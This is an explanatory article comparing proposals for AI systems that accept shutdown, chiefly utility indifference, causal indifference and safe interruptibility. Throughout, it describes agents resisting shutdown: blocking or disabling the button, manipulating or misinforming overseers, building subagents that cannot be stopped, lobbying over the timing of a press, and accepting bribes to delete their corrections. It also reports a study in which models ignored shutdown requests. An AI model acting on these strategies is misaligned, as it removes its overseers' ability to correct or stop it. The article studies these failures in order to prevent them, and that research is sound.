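# Utility indifference compared with other proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown

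## The shutdown problem and a common test for proposed solutions

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent (an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that shuts down on request, does not prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A simple program is easy to stop, but an agent may be capable enough to notice that somebody might stop it and to influence whether that happens.

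Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the problem in the form later work adopted. They also examined one answer, utility indifference, which gives the agent a compensatory reward at shutdown equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. Other researchers have taken different approaches. Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions during training not change the policy, or rule of behaviour, that a learner converges to. The off-switch game models a robot that is unsure what the human prefers and may therefore have a reason to let the human decide. The incomplete-preferences proposal aims for an agent with no preference about when it is shut down. A shutdown-seeking agent has shutdown as its only final goal. Each proposal has its own model and definition of success, so comparing them requires a common test.

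### Two statements of the problem

Soares and colleagues treat shutdown as a small version of a broader problem, corrigibility. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they list four criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

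In their formal version, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Its objective should favour shutdown after a press, give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and allow it to build subagents (other agents that it creates or directs) only if these also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue the goal its programmers specified. Soares and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to prove things about, and did not expect anyone to fit real machines with such buttons.

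In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) defines the problem more narrowly, as creating agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. This definition drops the requirements that agents repair the button, accept modification and pass obedience on to subagents. Thornley insists that agents be both shutdownable and useful, because if researchers can offer only agents that shut down and do little else, some developer may build one that is useful but not shutdownable. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is trivially shutdownable because it has no information about its off-switch and could not reach it anyway. But an agent with web access, robot limbs or a way to talk to people might disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats.

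The ban on causing a press is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is a fair point about honest warnings, but the ban is meant for cases like the one Soares and colleagues describe, in which an agent wants its button pressed, cannot reach it, and so does deliberate harm until its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues also grant that some acts that make a press more likely involve no manipulation.

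### Why most goals give an agent a reason to stay on

The usual argument is that an AI system would resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, imagines a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. Thornley quotes a shorter version by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. Shutdown-seeking agents are an attempt to use that exception.

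Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Their proof is for reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each state of the world and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state from which nothing else follows, so its reward is 1/2 on average. An agent that stays on and can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward gets 2/3 on average.

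The general proof uses a symmetry. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into one that makes it best to stay on, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state in which the agent could remain. This holds at least for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. The more such states there are, the more swaps are available. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that, in a model of this kind, only a very particular reward function would lead the agent to shut down.

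Several philosophers think people have concluded too much from arguments like these. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires and finds no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that keep more choices open later, but this is a weaker result. Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their ends, but most people sensibly do not try to get it because they would have to give up too much. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals but doubts that it predicts much, since ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing the agent's goals. Thorstad adds that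 an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that helping one goal is not the same as helping the whole set.

These objections weaken forecasts of catastrophe more than they weaken the case for working on the design problem. A designer needs a remedy if some useful goals reward resisting shutdown in some situations, as the coffee robot's goal does.

Current systems sometimes keep working when told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, each of which could check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest overall rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen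 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. A separate model labelled the reasons given for the failures. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the setting, the reason was that the task came first. This resembles the coffee robot, though a stated reason may not be the real cause. The most common reason on the second benchmark was doubt about whether the request was genuine, and on the first the models gave no reason in about half the failures.

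### Utility, indifference and a robot with three options

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent favours an outcome. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility to someone, an envelope holding three dollars has an expected utility of 3 for them, and so does a fair coin toss that pays six dollars on heads and nothing on tails.

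*The Shutdown Problem*, a companion piece by Thornley that defends incomplete preferences as a solution, treats a preference as a disposition to choose. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, so it can have preferences whether or not it has feelings. It can also lack a preference in two different ways, which Thornley illustrates with envelopes and careers.

A lack of preference between two options can be either indifference or a preferential gap. Indifference becomes a preference when either option improves at all. For example, a person offered two identical envelopes, each containing three dollars, has no preference between them, but will take whichever one gains a dollar. A preferential gap survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Someone offered careers as an accountant and a clown, at salaries that leave them unable to settle on either, will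 very likely still be unable to settle if the clown's salary rises by a dollar a year. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete. An agent that assigns every option an expected utility and always takes the highest has no gaps, because raising either of two equal utilities makes them unequal. Thornley's impossibility theorems depend on the difference between indifference and preferential gaps.

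The following example, adapted from Thornley, can be used to test all five proposals. A robot gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is shut down first. It can leave the shutdown button alone (Leave), in which case the human presses it with probability 0.5. It can also lower that probability to 0.1 (Block) or raise it to 0.9 (Provoke). Either of these actions reduces the robot's utility by 1, whether or not the human presses the button.

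| Option | Cost | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Block | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Provoke | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 |

A plain expected-utility maximiser blocks the shutdown button because it then finishes its task more often. The calculation doesn't include survival. Gallow's point about the downsides of resistance also applies here. Blocking adds 4 to the expected value of the task, so a robot that would lose more than 4 by blocking would leave the button alone. It isn't safe to assume that a capable agent would lose that much.

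Making shutdown attractive does not fix the robot. Suppose its designers give it 20 for shutting down after a press. Leave now scores 15, Block 10 and Provoke 18, so the robot gives up some of its score to get its own button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that a robot has an incentive to make such sacrifices to prevent a press if the score for shutdown is too low, or to cause one if it is too high.

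An apparently simpler fix is to penalize the robot for blocking the button. With an additional penalty of 5, Block scores 3 and the robot leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues distrust this kind of fix because the robot still benefits from making a press less likely. The penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways to do so that the designers' definition of "blocking" doesn't cover. They compare this to fitting a cooling unit inside a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no incentive to make a press less likely in the first place.

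### Carey and Everitt's three conditions

The robot example leaves out why the human presses the button and whether the human is better off for it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supply that side. Their model is a chain of five variables:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first decision, which may influence the human. H is the human's request, with H = 0 for a request to shut down. D2 is the agent's second decision, made in response to H. S records whether shutdown happens, and S = 0 means the system and all its subagents are off. U is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

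The running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for time spent in conversation. At D1 it can steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop. At D2 it can comply, or open a new chat window and continue. Separating D2 from S lets the model represent an agent that tries to comply but cannot, because at D1 it built subagents that do not stop. It can also represent the opposite case, where the human pulls the plug and the agent's decision at D2 makes no difference.

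Carey and Everitt impose three conditions. The first is obedience: the agent shuts down when asked. In symbols,

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The expression do(H = 0) means that the modeller sets the request directly, whether or not this human would have made it, so obedience also covers requests the human never makes.

The second condition, vigilance, concerns the human, though the agent's behaviour has to secure it. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever shutdown is needed. Write I for what the human knows at the moment of decision and U(S=0) for the utility the human would get with the system off. Then

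if E[U | I] < E[U(S=0) | I], then H = 0.

E stands for expected value, calculated under the agent's actual policy. If that policy includes hiding bad news, the human's expectation must account for this, so a secretive agent's silence can itself make a request necessary. A vigilant human may also make requests more often than necessary.

Caution is the third condition. Shutting the agent down must do no harm on average:

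E[U(S=0)] ≥ 0.

A chatbot that responds to a shutdown request by opening a new window is disobedient. One that would obey any shutdown request, but talks its user out of making one, leaves the user without vigilance. Caution addresses a less obvious problem, that an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a robot takes over a hospital's power supply, so that the human's utility is −3 if the robot keeps running and −10 if it is switched off. A well-informed human does not ask for shutdown, and the robot would have obeyed if asked, so obedience and vigilance both hold even though the human is left with a utility of −3.

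Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and they prove that such a policy gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. If continuing is worse than stopping in expectation, given the human's information, vigilance guarantees that the human requests shutdown and obedience guarantees that the agent complies, so the human gets the shutdown value. In every other situation, the human expects to do at least as well as under shutdown. Averaged over all situations, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Single runs can still go badly, since the guarantee is about the average.

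Weak shutdown instructability keeps vigilance and caution but requires obedience only to requests that actually occur, so that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. An agent with subagents that nobody can stop, working for a human who never has reason to request shutdown, passes the weak test but fails the full one. The weak form keeps the guarantee of zero, because the proof uses only requests that happen, but it no longer protects the human if they change their mind. Carey and Everitt show that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the human does no worse than under shutdown even after their values and behaviour shift, provided the shift leaves them vigilant.

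A second contrast, with what they call shutdown alignment, shows what obedience adds. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks it to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user says, but it works out what the user really values and shuts itself down at the right times. This agent is fine unless the user simply wants to be obeyed.

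The three conditions do not cover the whole problem as Soares and colleagues and Thornley state it. An agent can satisfy all three even if it provokes a press of the shutdown button and then shuts down harmlessly, or if it shuts down at once and never does any work. The conditions also allow some manipulation if the agent offsets it with benefits elsewhere. Carey and Everitt mention a system that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. The conditions are more useful for judging proposals than for building agents, because designers cannot simply program in vigilance and caution. Both refer to the human's true utility function, and if designers had that function, they could have the agent maximise it directly.

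### Six ways to fail

Between them, the criteria of Soares and colleagues, Thornley's statement and Carey and Everitt's conditions point to six failures.

- An agent blocks the button when it acts to make a press less likely or to keep a press from taking effect.
- It provokes a press when it acts to make the human, or anything else, press the button for the sake of what shutdown brings it.
- It manipulates or misinforms the human when it uses deception, threats, pressure or silence to distort the decision whether to ask for shutdown.
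- It lets the switch decay when it fails to maintain, repair or report a fault in the equipment that shutdown depends on.
- It builds subagents that do not shut down when it creates or directs other agents that keep running after it has stopped.
- It manages the news when it arranges in advance for shutdown to follow bad news and for continued operation to follow good news.

A dead switch and a subagent that cannot be stopped both break obedience, because a request no longer leads to S = 0. Both can happen without any hostility to the human, since an agent that sees no value in maintenance will neglect it. Misinforming the human undermines vigilance. Blocking breaks obedience if the robot cuts the wire, and undermines vigilance if it distracts the person nearby. Managing the news is harder to classify. Arranging for a press after bad news amounts to provoking one, which Carey and Everitt's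 conditions permit if shutdown is harmless. Preventing a press that would have followed good news is a form of blocking, and it becomes dangerous when what the agent counts as good news is also what would have led the human to press the button.

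## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for being shut down

The robot with three options blocked its button when shutdown was worth nothing to it and provoked a press when shutdown was worth 20. Utility indifference sets the value of shutdown between these two, at whatever the robot expected to gain by continuing, so that it has no reason to do either. The robot keeps its task, and its designers only have to cancel its motive for interfering with the button, which doesn't require a theory of human values.

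### Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI that meant to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, it might still defect, but it would most likely leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The person could then use the detonator to destroy the AI.

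The designers can't just look up the utility of defection and give destruction the same value. If they knew enough to do that, they would make defection worthless instead. Armstrong's formula avoids the problem. Let X be an event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives to go off if X = 1. Sort the possible worlds into groups that share a history up to X. In each group, call the worlds where X = 1 E1 and the rest E0, and write U(E1) and U(E0) for their average utilities. The agent's utility u stays as it is in E0. In E1 it becomes

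v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The subtraction removes the average value of the worlds with an explosion, and the addition replaces it with the average value of the worlds without one. Armstrong proves that the probability of the explosion then doesn't affect the agent's decisions before X. The designers must be able to read and edit the utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends the idea from destruction to any change of goals. In one example, an agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers which goal is right, and it foresees that they will say cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, count each at half value and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An indifferent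 agent pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or hurrying it. Armstrong limits this to changes the programmers have set the agent up to accept, so that strangers can't rewrite its goals. Shutdown is the special case in which the new goal is to switch off.

The most attractive claim for utility indifference is that it should persist in an agent much more capable than its controllers. Such an agent might find a way round a penalty for blocking the button, but an indifferent agent has nothing to gain from manipulating the button, however capable it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), who make this claim in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, also point out that the method requires only a simple adjustment to the agent's reward, even if the reward is too complicated for people to follow.

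### The construction step by step

In his 2010 paper, Armstrong preferred to use an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. But people press shutdown buttons, and an agent may be able to influence them, so Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their model, where people may press the button between the agent's two actions.

They start with two utility functions. The normal utility U_N scores how well the agent does its task. The shutdown utility U_S scores how completely it shuts down. If the agent simply used U_N when nobody pressed and U_S when somebody did, it would steer towards whichever case offered more. So they add a compensatory term f to the shutdown case:

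- with no press, U = U_N
- after a press, U = U_S + f(a)

Here a is the agent's first action, and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected from its task if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutdown itself, which removes its reason to cause a press.

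The amount f depends only on the agent's first action, which is already in the past by the time of a press. After a press, f is therefore the same whatever the agent does next, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change their order. An agent that sees a press does whatever scores best on U_S alone, which is to shut down. The definition of f is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

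Now take the expected utility of a first action if a press follows. It is

E[U_S | press, a] + E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a].

The agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press does not affect its first decision, which maximises expected normal utility given no press. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

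If the button is not pressed, the robot scores 10 for Leave and 9 for Block or Provoke. Compensation raises the score for a press to the same figure, so these are also the overall scores. Provoke, for instance, comes to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9. The robot leaves the button alone because interfering with it loses 1 point and gains nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same correction to a robot at a concert venue. The robot first gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, then works at the bar and earns 1 for every drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time, finds that it got a wristband wrong. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look the age they are. The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult and 0.99 if it gives them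 to everybody, so it gives them to teenagers too. When the designers treat the start of the bar shift as a change of goals and add the compensatory reward, the robot's future bar earnings no longer affect its decisions at the door, and it goes back to judging people by how old they look.

Soares and colleagues also prove that, until their agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it chooses exactly as a task-only agent would if it were certain that nobody would press. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues against installing that false belief directly. A highly capable agent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and because it would still prefer one outcome to the other, it might act to change those beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke show why changing the reward can have the same effect as changing the belief. If an agent can't influence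 an event and receives a fixed reward whenever the event occurs, it behaves as though the event were impossible. For example, someone who will get the same sum on heads whatever they bet may as well bet everything on tails.

### Why a fixed payment is fragile

It would be simpler to write one number into the robot and leave it there. Let c be a fixed payment for shutting down after a press. The three options then score:

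- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- Block: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c − 1 = 8 + 0.1c
- Provoke: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9c − 1 = 0.9c

Leave beats Block if c is above 7.5, and it beats Provoke if c is below 12.5. This margin exists only because interfering with the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the reduction is k instead, the safe range runs from 10 − 2.5k to 10 + 2.5k.

| Cost of Block or Provoke | Payments for which Leave is best |
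|---|---|
| 1 | between 7.5 and 12.5 |
| 0.5 | between 8.75 and 11.25 |
| 0.1 | between 9.75 and 10.25 |
| 0 | none; at exactly 10 all three options tie |

A more capable agent will usually find easier ways to influence people, so the margin shrinks. Soares and colleagues note that the compensation must approach the exact value as manipulation gets easier.

The compensation needed to keep the agent indifferent also changes with its circumstances. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by staying on, so the old compensation no longer covers the loss from being shut down. If the robot's task becomes worth 20 while its compensation stays at 10, Leave scores 15 and Block scores 18, so the robot prefers Block.

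Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same fragility in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. People press the button after six time steps unless the agent influences them. In any step, it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With perfect foresight, the agent lobbied for delay. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an early press.

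### Who works out the compensation

Designers would have to choose a fixed payment before switching the agent on, without knowing what it would later be able to achieve. Letting people choose the payment when they press the button is no better, because, as Holtman observes, the agent then has a reason to lobby them about the amount. Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the solution of having the agent itself calculate the compensation when the button is pressed. If the robot's task becomes worth 20, the compensation rises too, and Leave scores 20 while Block scores 19.

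The calculation has to use the agent's expectations even when they are wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designers should apply all their methods within the agent's model. Suppose the robot thinks its task is worth 14, while an outside accountant knows it is worth 10 and pays that amount. By the robot's estimate, Leave is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 and Block is worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 12.6, so it blocks. If the accountant had used the robot's mistaken value and paid 14, the robot would have left the button alone.

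The choice of situations to compare also matters. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a naive version that sets the compensation to what the agent would expect to receive once it had reached the state where shutdown can happen. This agent may still gain by avoiding that state, or by turning itself into an agent with no button. In Carey's example, the agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the state even slightly reduces its utility, but this result is brittle. Carey suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. A short note, *Indifference utility functions*, instead compares two situations in which the button is pressed. It assumes that a press occasionally fails to change the agent's goals, and sets the compensation to the difference between what the agent expects when a press fails and what it expects when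 a press works.

Leaving the calculation to the agent is potentially dangerous, according to Armstrong's 2010 paper, because the agent would be sorting possible worlds into groups while improving itself and revising its view of the world. But Armstrong acknowledges that people are unlikely to be able to sort the worlds correctly, and that an AI would be much better at it. He suggests keeping the adjustment as a simple piece of central code that people can verify. They could also use a cruder version of the utility function, one they understand, to check that the worlds with and without the event still have equal average value.

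Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the compensatory reward balances so exactly that an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it, and so has no reason to keep it. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent would expect to lose a little by deleting the reward. This makes the reward more stable, but the agent is no longer perfectly indifferent.

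### Holtman's version for agents that act many times

The model of Soares and colleagues has only two actions. Holtman's agent acts over and over and collects rewards as it goes, with later rewards counting for less. It earns normal rewards until the press and shutdown rewards afterwards. At the moment of the press it also receives a correction:

f = V(normal) − V(shutdown).

V(normal) is the total future reward that an agent with the normal goal would expect from that moment on, and V(shutdown) is the same for an agent with the shutdown goal. With this correction, the agent in the factory no longer lobbied. Holtman varied the number of time steps by which one lobbying action could move the button press, from 0.2 to 5, and in every run the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

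Holtman also proved that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal before the button press and one with the shutdown goal after it. The proof requires that the agent can always choose actions that keep its reward function intact, that the rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent holds, and that the rest of the world does not react to which one it holds. Holtman thinks engineers could approximate the last condition very closely. Without it, the agent has a reason to build a device that detects the switch to the shutdown goal and then sabotages the agent's work. Holtman offers a more complex correction that removes this problem.

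Unlike Soares and colleagues, Holtman treats the reward function as part of the world, where accidents or other agents can alter it. The agent then has a reason to protect the function, including the shutdown part as long as a press is possible. But a large enough bribe can outweigh that reason. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete its correction. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, it refused until the offer passed 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote excessive resources to guarding against remote dangers, such as meteorites, and give in easily to blackmail.

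The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the button alone. Holtman tested what happens when pressing or disabling the button changes the number of cars the agent makes in that step. If output fell by even 1%, the agent left the button alone. If output stayed the same, it was indifferent between leaving the button, pressing it and disabling it, which is the tie in the bottom row of the table. If output rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. Indifference removes the agent's reason to interfere, but designers still have to make interference reduce its output. Holtman suggests a control centre that regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue. People would press the button by stopping these messages, and to disable the button the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

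Indifference also makes the agent less efficient. Because it plans as if the button press will never come, it invests in things it will not get to use. One simulated agent gave up a step of production to improve its petrol line immediately before the press, although it could predict exactly when the press would come. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety, but it would recur often if the owner often corrected the agent.

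### Causal indifference: planning for both cases

An agent that plans only for the case without a press has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Causal indifference is meant to fix this. Carey and Everitt trace it to Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits the idea to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

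E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

As in the definition of obedience, do() sets the button's state directly. The agent plans for a world where someone has pressed the button and a world where nobody has, and gives each a fixed weight. Its actions can't change these weights, so it gains nothing by trying to influence whether anyone presses the button.

Let the shutdown utility be 0 if the robot shuts down after a press and −k if it keeps running. Leave then scores 10 + 0 = 10, and Block and Provoke score 9 + 0 = 9, as they do under utility indifference. The two methods give different results when the robot can do its task better in a way that would leave it unable to stop. If such an option raises the task's value to 11, a utility-indifferent robot takes it, because 11 is more than 10. A causally indifferent robot values the option at 11 − k, so it declines if k is more than 1. It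 has the same reason not to build subagents that nobody can stop.

Using do() instead of ordinary conditional probability also changes what an agent can infer about earlier events. If the agent conditions on the button not having been pressed, it can infer that whatever would have led to a press probably did not happen, and this inference creates the incentive to manage the news. If the modeller instead sets the button to "not pressed", the agent can infer nothing from this about what came before.

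Taylor objects that cutting that link makes the agent ignore most of what will probably happen, so it ends up with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. It may plan for a world where people want to shut it down but the button will not go down, and where they might turn to other means, such as bombs. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button sticks, but finds that remedy brittle and unrealistic. Arbital likewise suggests that the agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world little or no probability.

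Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a way to approximate the do() operation with a rare event that the agent can't influence. In the concert example, the robot's reward for serving drinks counts only if a human has randomly checked the visitor's identification. The robot can't change who gets checked or how old they are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But it also plans as if the 1% of cases with a check were the only ones that mattered, which is the kind of distortion Taylor worries about.

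### What each design guarantees

Carey and Everitt worked out when each design produces a shutdown-instructable policy, one that meets their conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. For both designs, they set the shutdown utility to −k if the system or any subagent keeps running, and to 0 otherwise.

Their Proposition 16 deals with utility indifference and has four conditions:

1. If the agent's first decision maximises expected normal utility given no shutdown request, the human is vigilant.
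2. After any such first decision, the agent is still able to shut down whenever the human actually asks.
3. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some chance that the human asks for shutdown and some chance that the human does not.
4. Whatever policy the agent follows, shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

If all four hold, some value of k makes the agent weakly shutdown instructable. The guarantee is limited to the weak form because utility indifference accounts only for requests that might actually occur.

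These conditions are demanding. The second excludes the problem of unstoppable subagents, since it requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. The fourth requires that caution have no downside, which rules out any setting where the agent could make itself indispensable, even if it never would. The robot that takes over a hospital's power supply breaks this condition just by having that option.

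Proposition 17, on causal indifference, has two conditions:

1. Once k is large enough, every policy that scores best on the causal objective keeps the human vigilant and makes shutdown harmless on average.
2. At least one obedient policy exists.

If both hold, some value of k makes the agent fully shutdown instructable. At least one policy must still keep obedience possible, but the agent's other options no longer have to, because the penalty leads it to choose such a policy. If a policy would leave the system running with probability p after a request, the expected penalty is k × p, and a large enough k makes this exceed anything the agent could gain from the task. The do() operation covers every request, including those the human would never make, so the agent is fully obedient even if one of the two outcomes has no real chance of occurring. Caution is also easier to satisfy because it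 has to hold only for the best-scoring policies.

Both rely on essentially the same assumption about vigilance, that an agent with no interest in influencing the shutdown request will leave the human able to tell when one is needed. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption. Nothing in either objective makes it true. In their counterexample, both kinds of agent manipulate the human for a small extra reward on the task, and the human then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would have wanted.

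## Safe interruptibility: learning as if interruptions never happened

Utility indifference assumes an agent that already knows what it can expect to gain by continuing. A learning agent has to work this out from experience, and if people keep stopping it, the interruptions become part of that experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a learner from drawing the wrong lesson from these interruptions. They considered temporary interruptions, in which an operator presses a red button and the agent does something safe for a while before it resumes working and learning.

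"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Half its outdoor work then earns nothing, so the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5 and the robot has more reason to stay inside and sort. The shutdowns have changed the task the robot is learning, even though the reward function was correct. A robot that could reach the shutdown button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

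### An interruption as a replaced action

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations and rewards alone and change its behaviour. During an interruption, a separate rule, the interruption policy, picks the agent's actions. It might make the robot stand still or step back from a cliff. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, such as a press of the button, and θ is the probability that the agent then responds. The learning algorithm processes the unusual action as if the agent had chosen it.

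A policy is safely interruptible if it still becomes optimal for the original task, regardless of what triggers the interruptions or what the agent does during them. Optimal here means optimal from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming nobody interrupts it again. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's policy and the best one to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. In both, θ must rise to 1, so that the agent eventually responds to every press.

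The policy that earns most while interruptions continue can fail this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 at every step by avoiding that route. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the totals are 2 and 1.8. If the agent responds to interruptions at least half the time, the first route is worth less than 1.75. The agent then earns more by avoiding it, and would still avoid it after the interruptions stopped.

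### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus its estimate for the next state, s′:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over all actions a′
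- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for working indoors and 2 for working outdoors, without discounting, but an operator interrupts 60% of its trips outside, reducing their reward to 0. Once outside, the robot can carry a box or stop, and an interruption makes it stop. Q-learning values going outside at 2 because it uses the value of the best action available there, which is carrying the box. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, so on average it values going outside at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

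| Algorithm | Value of going out | Choice | Average pay with interruptions | Pay once they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | Go out | 0.8 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 0.8 | Stay in | 1 | 1 |

The same interrupted trip can raise Q-learning's estimate and lower Sarsa's. If the current estimate for going out is 1.5 and α is 0.1, Q-learning changes it to 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.55, and Sarsa changes it to 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35.

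This only works if the robot's records show the action it took. If they list "carry" whenever the operator made it stop, the estimate for carrying falls to 0.8, and the Q-learning robot stays in too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a small simulated warehouse. On the short route to the goal, the agent had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the end of the episode. It could prevent this by making a detour to step on a button. An agent trained with A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to use the button. One trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed the code so that it learned from the action it had executed instead of the one it had proposed.

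### What the theorems cover

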